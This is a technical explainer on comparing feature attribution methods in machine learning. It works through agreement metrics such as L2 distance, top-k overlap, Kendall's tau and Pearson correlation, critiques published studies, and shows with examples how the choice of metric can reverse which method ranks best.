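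At 300 samples, the KernelSHAP results are possible but still noisy. If the runs are independent and right on average, the typical error of one run is the distance between two runs divided by √2, or about 0.67. That is large for scores that should add up to a change in probability of at most 1.

Müller and colleagues considered a network's explanations stable once moving to the next setting no longer halved the distance. By this rule, KernelSHAP was stable for all 20 networks at 150 samples. The rule is lenient because sampling error normally falls with the square root of the number of samples. Doubling the samples then reduces the distance by only 29 percent, so a method can count as stable while its error is still large.

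LIME's distances are far smaller throughout, but whether LIME is more stable relative to the size of its scores can't be determined without the vectors' norms, which the table doesn't include. Vectors with small scores have small distances between them, and a method that always returned zeros would have a distance of 0.

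## Top-k overlap and rank correlation

Top-1 agreement uses one feature from each attribution vector, and L2 distance uses every score. Intermediate measures compare either the few highest-scored features (top-k overlap) or the order of all features (rank correlation). They suit readers who care about more than the top feature but don't trust the size of the scores.

### Six measures from one study

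Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, defined six measures of agreement. Four compare the k features with the highest absolute scores. The other two compare the order of features within a set that the user chooses, although *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) applies them to all features.

Suppose two methods explain the same loan decision with these scores:

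| | Income | Age | Debt | Savings | Job tenure | Region |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Method A | 6 | 5 | −4 | 3 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Method B | 7 | −4 | −2 | 3 | 0.5 | 1 |

The next table gives all six results, with k = 4 for the top-k measures. The last column shows the average result if both methods chose the order and signs of the d = 6 features at random.

| Measure | Definition | Result | By chance |
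|---|---|---|---|
| Feature agreement | Share of the top k that both methods select | 4/4 = 1 | k/d = 0.67 |
| Sign agreement | Share that both select with the same sign | 3/4 = 0.75 | k/(2d) = 0.33 |
| Rank agreement | Share that both select in the same position | 2/4 = 0.50 | 1/d = 0.17 |
| Signed-rank agreement | Share that both select with the same sign and position | 1/4 = 0.25 | 1/(2d) = 0.08 |
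| Rank correlation | Spearman's rho between the two orders | 0.89 | 0 |
| Pairwise rank agreement | Share of feature pairs in the same order | 13/15 = 0.87 | 0.50 |

Both methods select the same four features, but they rank debt and savings in opposite orders and give age opposite signs. The agreement scores therefore range from 0.25 to 1 for this pair of vectors, whose cosine similarity is 0.48.

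The rank correlation of 0.89 comes from ordering the features by absolute score. Ordering them by signed score lowers it to 0.37, because age then ranks second for method A and last for method B. Krishna and colleagues specify absolute scores for selecting the top features, but their formula for rank correlation doesn't specify absolute or signed scores, so a researcher should state which they used.

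### What the data scientists wanted

Krishna and colleagues based these measures on interviews with 25 data scientists at US technology and finance companies. Twenty-one interviewees had often seen explanation methods disagree. The same number called the set of top features the most critical information in an explanation, and they typically looked at the top five to ten. Nineteen interviewees cared about signs, 18 about the order of the top features, and 16 about the relative order of particular features, such as salary and credit score. All but one thought the scores of different methods were not directly comparable, so none of the six measures uses the size of the scores.

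In a separate online study, 25 participants compared pairs of explanations and said which they would rely on. When the explanations disagreed, participants chose KernelSHAP 67 percent of the time it appeared and gradient times input 7 percent of the time it appeared. The paper also reports that, of the 14 participants who had met such disagreements in their own work, 12 (86 percent) described using arbitrary rules of thumb or having no way to resolve them.

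The researchers then applied the measures to six attribution methods. For a neural network trained on COMPAS, they set k to 5 of the 7 features. Feature agreement and pairwise rank agreement were slightly higher than the other measures. But two sets of five features out of seven must share at least three, so feature agreement can't fall below 0.60, and choosing features at random gives 0.71 on average. Part of the difference between the measures therefore comes from how high each would be by chance.

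Gradients agreed strongly with SmoothGrad, and gradient times input agreed strongly with integrated gradients, but the two pairs agreed poorly with each other. This matches Koenen and Wright's distinction between slopes and contributions.

On AG News, Krishna and colleagues set k to 11, a quarter of the average text length. Rank agreement was below 0.1 for most pairs of methods, but random orders would give only about 0.02. On images, they compared LIME and KernelSHAP by region and found a feature agreement of 0.95 and a rank correlation of 0.90. Integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, compared pixel by pixel, had a rank correlation of 0.001. They suggest that the size of the image units explains the difference, but the two comparisons also used different methods. The regions came from object outlines, which usually divide an image into only a few parts, and this made high overlap easier to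 reach.

### Choosing k

Two random sets of k features, drawn from d, share a fraction k/d on average, so feature agreement tends to rise with k and always reaches 1 when k equals d. It can be corrected for chance in the same way that Cohen's kappa corrects top-1 agreement, by subtracting k/d from the observed overlap and dividing by 1 − k/d. Pratama and Tseng report eight shared columns out of ten, from a total of 17, and the correction lowers this agreement from 0.80 to 0.51.

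A fixed k also causes a problem when texts differ in length. With k = 11, two random selections share on average 11 percent of their words in a text of 100 words, and all of them in a text of 11. Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens (2023), in *Dynamic Top-k Estimation Consolidates Disagreement between Feature Attribution Methods*, therefore let k vary by sentence and by method. They select each sentence's peaks, which are the tokens that score higher than both neighbours and above the sentence's average.

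They tested this on a language model that judges whether one sentence follows from another. The inputs averaged 21 tokens, and people asked to mark the important ones highlighted about four. Their measure, agreement@k, takes every token that at least one method selected and averages the share of methods that selected it. If two methods each select k tokens and share m of them, this gives

$$\text{agreement@}k=\frac{k}{2k-m}$$

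Two methods with no token in common therefore score 0.5, and two that share half their tokens score 0.67.

With a fixed k, comparisons involving integrated gradients or gradient times input had the lowest agreement. Choosing k from the peaks raised agreement for both methods. For gradient times input, summed agreement across methods was 0.10 higher than with k = 1, but only 0.02 higher than with k = 4, and no higher than with k above 5. Integrated gradients had 7.3 peaks per input on average, so some of its improvement over k = 4 probably came from selecting more tokens. The approach also needs features with a meaningful order, which table columns lack. For tables, plotting the overlap and the chance level for several values of k avoids relying on one value.

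### Thresholds on the score

Image researchers often select every pixel scoring above a threshold instead of a fixed number of pixels. The number selected then differs between methods, depending on how their scores are distributed. Aksoy (2025), in *Systematic Evaluation of Attribution Methods*, showed that changing the threshold alone can change which method ranks best.

Aksoy used seven methods to explain a skin-cancer classifier's output for 500 images, and rescaled each attribution map to a range of 0 to 1. The score was intersection over union (IoU), which is the area shared by the selected pixels and the outlined lesion, divided by the total area they cover. Of the four methods below, XRAI scores image regions using integrated gradients, and Grad-CAM is a form of class activation mapping.

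| Method | IoU at threshold 0.3 | IoU at 0.5 | IoU at 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| XRAI | 0.278 | 0.233 | 0.148 |
| Integrated gradients with SmoothGrad | 0.198 | 0.110 | 0.054 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.186 | 0.127 | 0.067 |
| LIME | 0.157 | 0.157 | 0.157 |

LIME ranks fourth of the seven methods at a threshold of 0.3 and first at 0.7, although its IoU is the same at all three thresholds. Its maps must have had almost no values between 0.3 and 0.7, so every threshold selected the same regions. The other methods selected fewer pixels as the threshold rose. A small selection has a low IoU even if every pixel is inside the lesion. For example, a selection that covers 5 percent of the lesion and nothing else has an IoU of 0.05.

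To avoid choosing a single threshold, Aksoy computes the area under the curve of IoU across 19 thresholds from 0.05 to 0.95, which ranks XRAI first (0.184) and LIME second (0.141). Giving every threshold equal weight is still a choice. The areas are also not comparable with single IoU values. LIME's IoU is the same at every threshold, and its area is 10 percent lower than that value only because the range of thresholds is 0.9 wide.

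This study compares each attribution map with a lesion outline, so its results show how well each method locates the lesion. A faithful explanation would score badly if the classifier relied on the surrounding skin. But a threshold would affect a comparison between two attribution maps in the same way.

### Top-k lists with ties

Feature agreement ignores the order of the top-ranked features, while rank agreement doesn't count a feature if its position differs by even one place. Ronald Fagin and colleagues developed a distance in 2003 and 2004 that gives partial credit for such near matches and can handle ties. *A Comparative Study of Importance Attribution to Columns in Deep Learning* (Levi-Yosefi, Agmon and colleagues, 2026) used it to compare methods that score the columns of relational databases, which store data in several linked tables.

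They first group nearly equal scores. Going down the list, they start a new group when a score falls more than 1 percent of the method's score range below the highest score in the current group. Columns in a group share their average rank. Every column outside the top k gets the rank (d + k + 1)/2, the average of the positions left over. The distance is the sum of the absolute differences between each column's two ranks, σ<sub>1</sub> and σ<sub>2</sub>. Dividing by the distance between two lists with nothing in common, which simplifies to kd, gives a similarity:

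$$\text{similarity}=1-\frac{\sum_{j=1}^{d}|\sigma_1(j)-\sigma_2(j)|}{k\,d}$$

In the loan example with k = 3, method A's list is income, age, debt and method B's is income, age, savings. Unlisted features get rank 5. Debt and savings each have rank 3 in one list and rank 5 in the other, so the distance is 4 and the similarity is 1 − 4/18 = 0.78. If the lists differed only in first place, the distance would be 8 and the similarity 0.56. Feature agreement is 2/3 in both cases.

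The similarity expected by chance again rises with k. For random orders without ties, the formula gives an average similarity of about 0.19 when k is a fifth of the columns, 0.42 when it is half and 0.67 when it is all of them. Even two exactly reversed orders score 0.5 in that last case.

Levi-Yosefi and colleagues compared four methods on eight prediction tasks with two types of neural network. The methods were leave-one-out for whole columns, two estimates of Shapley values, and mask learning, which searches for a small set of columns that preserves the predictions. Most methods agreed closely when the network predicted a number, and agreement grew with k, as it would by chance alone. They agreed less when the network predicted a category. Each database supplied one task of each kind, so differences in the number of columns can't explain that gap. Leave-one-out often ranked columns much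 as the Shapley estimates did, and its median running time was about a ninth of KernelSHAP's.

Ties still affected which columns entered the top k, because mask learning gave many columns the maximum score of 1 and alphabetical order decided among them. The two Shapley estimates also disagreed further down the list in some tasks, even though convergence checks showed both had settled. The study attributes this to their different estimation methods. But both estimate the same quantity, so some error must remain, and most columns had scores so low that a small error could reorder them.

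### How near-zero features dominate rank correlation

Rank correlation gives these low-scored features as much weight as the important ones. Its two common versions are Kendall's tau and Spearman's rho. Without ties, tau is twice the pairwise rank agreement minus 1, which gives 0.73 in the loan example. For d features without ties, rho is:

$$\rho=1-\frac{6\sum_{j}\delta_j^2}{d(d^2-1)}$$

Here δ<sub>j</sub> is the difference between feature j's two ranks. Squaring this difference makes rho more sensitive than tau to one feature that moves a long way. Swapping the top two features lowers each measure by the same amount as swapping the bottom two.

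Suppose 5 of 100 features matter and the other 95 have scores near zero. Of the 4,950 feature pairs, 4,465 contain two unimportant features and only 10 contain two important ones.

| Case | Kendall's tau |
|---|---|
| Same order for the important five, unrelated order for the rest | 0.10 on average |
| Reversed order for the important five, same order for the rest | 0.996 |

Kendall's tau can be low even when two methods agree on the most important features, or high when they reverse the order of the top few. Computing tau only for features in either method's top k removes most of the noise from low-ranked features.

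### Pearson instead of Kendall

Jukić, Tutek and Šnajder (2022), in *Easy to Decide, Hard to Agree*, recommend replacing Kendall's tau with Pearson correlation for this reason. Their example is the sentence "The old Japanese movie Rashomon is great". One method gives the first six words scores that rise from 0.01 to 0.06 and gives "great" a score of 1. The other gives the six words the same scores in reverse order and gives "great" 0.80. Both methods give a high score only to "great", but tau is −0.43, while the Pearson correlation is 0.99.

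They then compared attribution methods on two language models and four sets of texts. Each cell below gives tau followed by the Pearson correlation, averaged over five training runs. IG is integrated gradients, and GradSHAP is a version of it that averages over baselines.

| Texts | LSTM: GradSHAP and IG | LSTM: DeepLIFT and IG | DistilBERT: GradSHAP and IG | DistilBERT: DeepLIFT and IG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
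| SUBJ (film snippets) | 0.62, 0.78 | 0.43, 0.64 | 0.36, 0.58 | 0.12, 0.21 |
| SST (review sentences) | 0.70, 0.87 | 0.35, 0.54 | 0.31, 0.54 | 0.10, 0.20 |
| TREC (questions) | 0.66, 0.85 | 0.15, 0.33 | 0.42, 0.71 | 0.12, 0.26 |
| IMDB (full reviews) | 0.68, 0.94 | 0.28, 0.60 | 0.29, 0.55 | 0.13, 0.27 |

Pearson is higher in every cell, and Jukić and colleagues take this as a sign that tau harshly penalises small differences between scores, but the two coefficients also have different scales. For normally distributed scores, tau equals (2/π) arcsin r, where r is the Pearson correlation, so an r of 0.54 corresponds to a tau of 0.36 even without unusual noise near zero. On SST, the LSTM's tau for DeepLIFT and IG was 0.35. The argument is stronger for IMDB, where an r of 0.60 would correspond to a tau of 0.41 but the observed tau was only 0.28. IMDB's full reviews contain many unimportant words,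 so swaps between near-zero scores should matter most there.

The choice between tau and Pearson correlation also affected whether a training penalty appeared to increase agreement. Jukić and colleagues tested conicity, a penalty that keeps a network's internal representations of different words from becoming too similar. For the LSTM on IMDB, the penalty raised tau from 0.47 to 0.52 but lowered Pearson from 0.72 to 0.64. On SUBJ, it lowered tau from 0.52 to 0.48 and raised Pearson from 0.66 to 0.70.

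Pearson correlation is a reasonable choice when one or two words should determine the result. In the Rashomon example, though, "great" determines the correlation almost by itself, so Pearson would not reflect a disagreement about the second most important word. Pearson is also unstable when scores barely vary, unlike cosine similarity (0.995 in the same example).

### Small shifts in images

In images, the top-k overlap can be near zero for two maps that look alike, because moving every selected pixel by one position may leave few exact matches. *Rethinking Robustness of Model Attributions* (Kamath, Mittal and colleagues, 2024) studies this by comparing one method's attributions before and after a tiny change to the image. It proposes LENS, a locality-sensitive alternative that counts a top pixel as matched if it lies within w pixels horizontally, vertically or diagonally of any top pixel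 in the other map. LENS has two versions, one for each direction of the comparison.

For one flower photograph with k = 1,000, exact overlap was 0.14. With a tolerance of two pixels, 62 percent of the original map's top pixels had a match in the new map, and 40 percent of the new map's top pixels had a match in the original. On MNIST, a set of small images of handwritten digits, the average for integrated gradients rose from about 0.4 to above 0.9 with a tolerance of one pixel.

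A tolerance also makes chance matches more common. MNIST images have 784 pixels, and Kamath and colleagues used k = 100. Two random selections would have an exact overlap of 0.13 but a LENS score of about 0.7 with a one-pixel tolerance. After the same correction for chance, the MNIST results are roughly 0.3 for exact overlap and 0.7 for LENS. Small shifts therefore explain much of the apparent instability, though the improvement is smaller than it appears from the raw scores.

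Kamath and colleagues also asked people to compare original and altered attribution maps, and classed 70 percent of responses as agreeing with LENS. This is weak support, because they counted every response as agreeing unless the person preferred the original map, even if the person saw no difference between the two.

The highest-scored pixels often cluster in one part of an image, so the paper proposes selecting the highest-scored pixel, excluding its neighbours, and repeating. On an ordinarily trained ImageNet classifier, plain gradients were the most stable of three methods by exact overlap (0.38, against 0.29 for DeepLIFT and 0.26 for integrated gradients). With pixels selected this way and a tolerance of three, plain gradients were the least stable (0.83, against 0.85 for DeepLIFT and 0.84 for integrated gradients).

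### Ranking the agents in a team

Rank correlation is easier to interpret when there are few features and all of them matter. In *Agents That Matter* (Lu, Huang and colleagues, 2026), the features are four to six language-model agents that work on a task together, and an agent's score is its effect on the team's success. The study compared leave-one-out scores with exact Shapley values for four interventions: removing an agent, asking a language model to estimate the effect of its removal, replacing its underlying model, and improving its prompt. The mean Spearman correlation ranged from 0.66 for model replacement to 0.82.

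With only five agents, agreement on one obvious choice can account for much of the rank correlation between two methods. If both methods put the same agent first and order the other four at random, the expected correlation is 0.5. Lu and colleagues found evidence of this effect in teams that can't function without a particular agent, such as the one that writes the code. When they recomputed the Shapley values with that agent always present, the correlation among the remaining agents fell by 0.11 on average.

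Redundant agents lowered the correlation much further, to between 0.10 and 0.50 on WorkBench, a set of office tasks where two agents had the same role. As in the OR game, leave-one-out scores were near zero, while Shapley values credited both agents for their work in smaller teams.

The differences in ranking had little practical effect when Lu and colleagues removed the highest-ranked agents first. They tested this on PlanCraft, a Minecraft planning benchmark, using teams without a coordinator. The success rate, averaged over the successive removals, was between 0.263 and 0.270 for every attribution method. Leave-one-out used between a twelfth and a half of the tokens needed by the methods based on many combinations of agents.

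## How the choice of metric reverses a ranking of methods

Three methods can each rank first on a different measure. Suppose the reference attribution is r = (5, 4, 1, 0), and we compare methods A, B and C with it. The last row of the table is a vector of zeros, meaning that no feature had any effect.

| Method | Vector | Same top feature as r | Cosine similarity | L2 distance | L2 distance after unit-norm scaling |
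|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (6, 0, 0, 3) | Yes | 0.690 | 5.20 | 0.79 |
| B | (9, 10, 2, 0) | No | 0.987 | 7.28 | 0.16 |
| C | (3, 4, 1, 2) | No | 0.901 | 2.83 | 0.44 |
| All zeros | (0, 0, 0, 0) | Undefined | Undefined | 6.48 | Undefined |

A does best on top-1 agreement because it is the only method that ranks feature 1 highest, but it gives feature 2 a score of 0 and ranks feature 4, which had no effect, second. B does best on cosine similarity because its proportions are nearly right, although its scores add up to 21 and the reference scores add up to only 10. C does best on L2 distance. Its scores also add up to 10, but it gives feature 1 two points too few and feature 4 two too many.

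B's L2 distance from the reference is large almost entirely because its scores are too big. The difference in length between the two vectors accounts for 50.7 of the squared distance of 53, or about 96 percent. Even the vector of zeros, which contains no information about the features, is closer to the reference than B. Halving B's scores gives (4.5, 5, 1, 0), which is only 1.12 from the reference, much closer than C. B also wins on L2 distance after unit-norm scaling, so a researcher who normalizes the vectors first has in effect chosen B over C. Scaling doesn't help B on top-1 agreement, because feature 2 stays above feature 1.

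Which method is best depends on how people will use the scores. A is best for a lender that has to name one main reason. B best shows how the features compare with each other, as long as nobody reads its scores as amounts. C is best when the scores are read as estimates of how much each feature added to the output.

Adding more measures doesn't settle which method is closest to the reference. B also has the highest Kendall's tau (0.67, against 0.33 for C and 0.18 for A), and it has the same top two features as the reference. But cosine similarity, tau and top-k overlap all ignore the overall size of the scores, so B would do just as well on all three if its scores were a hundred times too large.

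### When the measures must agree

If a method's vector is close enough to the reference, it must also have the same top feature. How close depends on the margin m, the gap between the highest and second-highest reference scores. For a rival to overtake the top feature, the errors in their two scores must together close this gap. The shortest error vector that does so lowers the top score by m/2 and raises the rival's score by m/2. Its length is m/√2, which gives the first guarantee:

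$$\|a-r\|<\frac{m}{\sqrt2}\;\Rightarrow\;\text{same top feature}$$

The margin of r is 1, so the limit is 0.71. The vector (4.5, 4.5, 1, 0) is exactly this distance from r, and its first two features tie.

Cosine similarity has a similar limit. Rescaling a vector by a positive number doesn't change its top feature, so only its direction matters. The nearest direction in which a rival ties with the top feature is at an angle to r whose sine is m/(√2‖r‖). Any vector at a smaller angle has the same top feature:

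$$\cos(a,r)>\sqrt{1-\frac{m^2}{2\|r\|^2}}\;\Rightarrow\;\text{same top feature}$$

For r, the cosine must exceed 0.994 to guarantee the same top feature. B's cosine is slightly too low, at 0.987. The next table inverts the formula to give the margin needed for this guarantee at a given cosine.

| Cosine similarity | Margin needed, as a share of the reference's norm |
|---|---|
| 0.999 | 6% |
| 0.99 | 20% |
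| 0.95 | 44% |
| 0.90 | 62% |

The margin of r is 15 percent of its norm, so even a cosine of 0.99 doesn't guarantee the same top feature. For example, (4.4, 4.6, 1, 0) has a cosine of 0.991 with r but a different top feature. The required cosine is higher when many features share the attribution. If one feature scores 2 and 99 others score 1, the cosine must exceed 0.998. If a reference has no negative scores, its margin can't exceed its norm, so a cosine of 0.71 or less never guarantees the same top feature.

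The same calculation helps interpret errors in Shapley benchmarks. Musco and Witter's Leverage SHAP had a median relative error of 0.10 on one dataset. With an error of that size, the top feature is guaranteed to be correct only if the margin is more than 14 percent of the reference's norm.

These limits describe the worst case, in which the whole error falls on two features. Errors spread over many features are less likely to change which feature ranks first. Suppose 100 scores have independent, normally distributed errors of equal typical size. Even if the error vector is ten times as long as the guaranteed limit, a feature that trails the top one by m has only a 16 percent chance of overtaking it. Over a dataset, the first guarantee therefore gives a cautious minimum for top-1 agreement. If the distance is below m/√2 for 70 of 100 applicants, the methods must agree on the top feature for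 at least those 70.

A matching top feature guarantees much less about the other measures. The vectors (1, 1, 1, 0, 0) and (1, 0, 0, 1, 1) overlap only in the first feature. Raising that feature's score slightly in both makes it the sole top feature, but the cosine stays at about 0.33. Two non-negative vectors with the same top feature can have a cosine as low as about 2/(d + 1), where d is the number of features. With 101 features, that is about 0.02. L2 distance has no upper limit, because multiplying one vector by a large enough number makes the distance as large as you like without changing the top feature.

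If two methods' attribution vectors for a given input have the same L2 norm, cosine similarity and L2 distance to the reference vector rank the methods in the same order, whatever the reference's norm.

### A reversal in trained networks

Müller and colleagues found a large reversal in trained networks. They compared five methods: plain gradients, SmoothGrad, integrated gradients, KernelSHAP and LIME. In addition to the 20 AG News networks, they trained 100 on each of the three tabular datasets: Dry Bean (16 features), Breast Cancer (30) and Ionosphere (34). Networks trained on the same data differed only in their random starting weights. They kept the networks whose accuracy was within 5 percent of the best, 270 in total.

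Five methods form ten pairs. For each network, Müller and colleagues averaged the difference between the two methods in each pair over held-out inputs, then ranked the pairs from most similar (1) to least similar (10). They ranked the pairs separately by L2 distance and by top-k disagreement, which is higher when two methods share fewer of the k features with the highest absolute scores. They set k to 4 for Dry Bean, 8 for Breast Cancer and Ionosphere, and 11 for AG News.

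| Pair of methods | Rank by L2 distance, all three tables | Median rank by top-k disagreement, Dry Bean and Breast Cancer |
|---|---|---|
| Gradients and SmoothGrad | 1 | 2 |
| Gradients and integrated gradients | 2 | 10 |

Gradients and integrated gradients were the second most similar pair by L2 distance in every network. But they were the least similar pair by top-k disagreement in at least half of the networks for Dry Bean and at least half of those for Breast Cancer. The pair's rank by top-k disagreement varied so widely between the Dry Bean networks that a study of only one network could have found almost any rank.

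The size of the scores may explain the reversal, although Müller and colleagues did not test this. Their networks output probabilities through a softmax function. When such a network assigns a class a probability near 1, a small change in the input barely changes that probability, so the gradient is close to zero. The L2 distance from a near-zero vector to any other vector is roughly the other vector's norm. Gradients will therefore appear close to any method that gives small scores, even if the two methods score different features.

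The vectors below illustrate this.

| Method | Vector |
|---|---|
| Gradients | (0.02, 0.01, 0, 0) |
| Integrated gradients | (0, 0, 0.2, 0.1) |
| A third method | (0, 0, 0.6, 0.3) |

Gradients and integrated gradients have an L2 distance of 0.22 but have none of their top two features in common. Integrated gradients and the third method have an L2 distance of 0.45, yet they share both top features and have a cosine similarity of 1. Ranking by L2 distance therefore puts the wrong pair first for anyone who wants to know whether two methods identify the same features.

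Two observations fit this explanation. First, Müller and colleagues point out that the softmax keeps gradient-based scores within a limited range, while KernelSHAP and LIME produced L2 distances above 1 on every dataset when the researchers compared different networks. Second, the high top-k disagreement is consistent with Koenen and Wright's distinction between slopes and contributions. Testing the explanation directly would require the vectors' norms or cosine similarities, which the study did not use.

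Müller and colleagues also checked how consistently different networks ranked the ten pairs. On Breast Cancer, the average Kendall's tau between two networks' rankings was 0.94 with L2 distance and 0.66 with top-k disagreement. Each figure compares networks under a single measure, so it doesn't show how well the two measures agree. The averages probably overstate the consistency, because they leave out every comparison in which tau was not statistically significant. With only ten pairs, that excludes any tau between about -0.51 and 0.51.

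For a version of top-k disagreement that also requires matching signs, tau on Dry Bean averaged 0.57 with a standard deviation of 0.38. The standard deviation couldn't be that large if every value lay between 0.51 and 1, so some networks must have ranked the pairs in largely opposite orders.

If one method's scores are always small, L2 distance will give nearly the same ranking for every network, regardless of which features the methods select. Its higher consistency therefore doesn't make it the better measure.

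The choice of measure also affected how different the networks seemed. Müller and colleagues compared the explanations that one method gave for two networks with nearly identical predictions. With gradient-based methods on the tabular datasets, L2 distances between networks were small and varied little. Top-k disagreement was high and varied widely in nearly all cases. A researcher using L2 distance could conclude that the networks had learned much the same strategy, while one using top-k disagreement could conclude that they had learned many different ones. Müller and colleagues advise against relying on either type of measure alone unless there is a reason to think it suits the context.

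### Accurate scores and accurate rankings

A sampling method can estimate Shapley values more accurately than another and still be worse at finding the top features. Suppose two features have Shapley values of 5 and 4. One method's errors shift both estimates by the same amount, so it always ranks the two features correctly. Another method's errors are smaller but independent, so they can reverse the order.

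| Errors | Equally likely estimates | Mean squared error | Correct top feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both +2 or both −2 | (7, 6), (3, 2) | 4 | 100% |
| Each +1 or −1, independently | (6, 5), (6, 3), (4, 5), (4, 3) | 1 | 75% |

Shared errors cancel when one estimate is subtracted from the other. If X and Y are the two features' estimates, the variance of their difference is:

$$\operatorname{Var}(X-Y)=\operatorname{Var}(X)+\operatorname{Var}(Y)-2\operatorname{Cov}(X,Y)$$

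The covariance measures how much the errors move together. It affects the order of the features but not the mean squared error, which depends only on each estimate's own error.

Kolpaczki, Nielen and Hüllermeier (2025) used this fact in *Antithetic Sampling for Top-k Shapley Identification* to design CMCS (comparable marginal contributions sampling). CMCS draws one random set of features and measures every feature's contribution to that set, adding the feature if it is absent and removing it if it is present. With n features, this gives n contributions from n + 1 evaluations of the model. ApproShapley, a standard form of permutation sampling, gets n contributions from n evaluations but adds each feature to a different set.

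In theory, CMCS should have a slightly higher mean squared error than ApproShapley, by about 7 percent with 14 features. Kolpaczki and colleagues confirmed this on prediction tasks with 10 to 20 features, few enough to compute the exact Shapley values. But CMCS was clearly better than ApproShapley at finding the top k features. Two stronger methods, KernelSHAP and Stratified SVARM, ranked in the top two on both measures, but in opposite orders.

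The researchers measured top-k error by how far the worst mistake lay from the k-th highest Shapley value. Confusing two nearly equal features therefore added little error, so CMCS's advantage can't come merely from breaking near-ties correctly. In a separate experiment, they built the method up in steps. The error fell when all features joined sets of the same size, and fell again when they all joined the same set. The largest drop came from reusing model evaluations, but ApproShapley also reuses them, so reuse doesn't explain CMCS's lead over it.

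CMCS searches for the highest signed scores, and its advantage may not hold for absolute scores. If the Shapley values are 5 and −4, an error of −2 in both estimates gives 3 and −6. The signed order is still right, but the second feature now has the larger absolute score. Kolpaczki and colleagues leave the search for the highest absolute values to future work.

Small margins also make the top features harder to confirm. In one test, the algorithms sampled until they could guarantee the top five features to within 0.0005 with 99 percent probability. For a sentiment classifier with 14 features, the most efficient algorithm needed 447,252 model evaluations on average, while computing all 14 Shapley values exactly takes only 16,384. The number of evaluations varied greatly between inputs, so a few inputs with nearly tied features may account for much of the average.

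### Stability scores for image explanations

Reversals also occur when researchers compare a method's explanations before and after altering an image. *Feature Attribution Stability Suite* (Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar, 2026) tested how much an explanation changes when an image is rotated, shifted, brightened, compressed or made noisier. It compared explanations only when the predicted class stayed the same. The test covered four methods, four networks and about 70,000 images from three datasets.

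The study averaged three measures of stability into a composite. SSIM (structural similarity) compares brightness and pattern in small windows of two attribution maps. The other two are Spearman's rank correlation and the Jaccard index, which is the intersection over union of the 100 highest scores in each map. These are the results for ImageNet.

| Method | SSIM | Rank correlation, rescaled to run from 0 to 1 | Top-100 Jaccard | Composite |
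|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.885 | 0.966 | 0.314 | 0.722 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.706 | 0.603 | 0.060 | 0.457 |
| GradientSHAP | 0.681 | 0.570 | 0.037 | 0.429 |
| LIME | 0.342 | 0.582 | 0.072 | 0.332 |

Grad-CAM comes first on every measure, so its lead doesn't depend on the choice of metric. LIME is last on SSIM and on the composite but second on the Jaccard index, as it is on the other two datasets. SSIM varies most between these methods, so it largely determines the composite and accounts for nearly all of the gap between integrated gradients and LIME.

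LIME's second place may partly reflect how it scores images. It divided each image into about 100 regions and gave every pixel in a region the same score. An average region contains about 500 pixels and so has about 1,500 scores across the three colour channels. The top 100 scores will therefore usually come from a single region, and the software's tie-breaking rule determines which of that region's tied scores make the top 100. The Jaccard index may then mainly measure how often the same region ranked first.

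Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar conclude that LIME preserves the order of features relatively well, because its rank correlation is close to those of the two gradient-based methods. But the composites match a plain average of the three columns only if the rank correlations are already on a scale from 0 to 1, where unrelated orders score 0.5. LIME's 0.582 would then correspond to a Spearman correlation of 0.16, compared with 0.21 for integrated gradients and 0.93 for Grad-CAM. LIME and the two gradient-based methods would have similar values because all three preserve the order poorly.

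The measures compare attribution maps pixel by pixel, so a map that correctly moves with an object when the image is rotated or shifted would look unstable. Grad-CAM's maps are coarse, which probably makes them less sensitive to such movements.

### Earlier evidence from eye tracking

Researchers who predict where people look in a picture met the same problem before most of these attribution studies. *What do different evaluation metrics tell us about saliency models?* (Bylinskii, Judd and colleagues, 2016) examined eight measures for comparing a predicted map with a map of human eye fixations, using data from 39 people who each viewed 300 images.

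Two simple predictors of where people look in an image show how a reversal can arise. One uses a single person's fixations to predict everyone else's. The other, the centre prior, always predicts the middle of the image.

| Measure | Single person | Centre prior | Better predictor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Histogram intersection | 0.38 | 0.45 | Centre prior |
| Pearson correlation | 0.53 | 0.38 | Single person |

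Histogram intersection scales both maps to sum to 1, then adds up the smaller of the two values at each pixel. A single person looks at only a few places, so their map is blank in many areas where other people looked, and histogram intersection penalizes these gaps heavily. Pearson correlation penalizes missed areas and false alarms equally. The single person's map ranks above the centre prior on five of the eight measures and below it on the other three.

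Bylinskii and colleagues tested the effect of gaps by deleting a random quarter of the above-average pixels from the human fixation maps. They expressed each loss as a percentage of the difference between a perfect score and chance. The loss was 15 percent for Pearson correlation, 33 percent for histogram intersection and 122 percent for KL divergence, a measure from information theory that penalizes zeros severely. Under KL divergence, a map that kept three quarters of those pixels therefore scored worse than a uniform guess. KL divergence would similarly penalize attribution methods that set many scores to exactly zero.

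Most of the eight measures still ranked prediction models similarly, with rank correlations of 0.76 to 0.98 between five of them. The measures agreed more closely after researchers adjusted the models for blur, scale and the tendency to look at the centre, so much of the disagreement came from general properties of the maps. Similarly, unit-norm scaling removes the conflict between cosine similarity and L2 distance in the four-feature example.

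### Rankings that held up

Some methods keep their lead when the measure changes. *MaxShapley* (Patel, Zhou and Fanti, 2025) studies search engines that use a language model to write an answer from several web sources. Its method divides credit among the sources so that publishers can be paid for their contributions. A language model splits the answer into key points and scores how well each source supports each point. The value of a set of sources is the sum of the highest support score that any source in the set gets for each key point. This simple form makes exact Shapley values quick to compute.

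Suppose three sources support one key point with scores of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8. All three share the first 0.2 equally, the two stronger sources share the next 0.3 equally, and the strongest source gets the last 0.3. The credits are 0.07, 0.22 and 0.52, which add up to 0.8 before rounding.

Patel and colleagues tested MaxShapley on 295 questions with six sources each. They measured the Jaccard index between the top-ranked sources and those that people had marked as relevant. They also computed Kendall's tau with exact Shapley values based on a language model's grades for whole answers. MaxShapley needed fewer tokens than its competitors to reach the same quality on both measures. On the MuSiQUE questions, KernelSHAP needed at least 15 times as many tokens to match MaxShapley's Jaccard index, but 7 to 9 times as many to match its tau.

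Changing the reference changed one ranking. Exact Shapley values come first on tau by construction, because they are its reference, but MaxShapley matched the human labels better on two of the three sets of questions. Patel and colleagues treat neither reference as perfect, and suggest that inconsistent grades from the language model make the exact values noisy.

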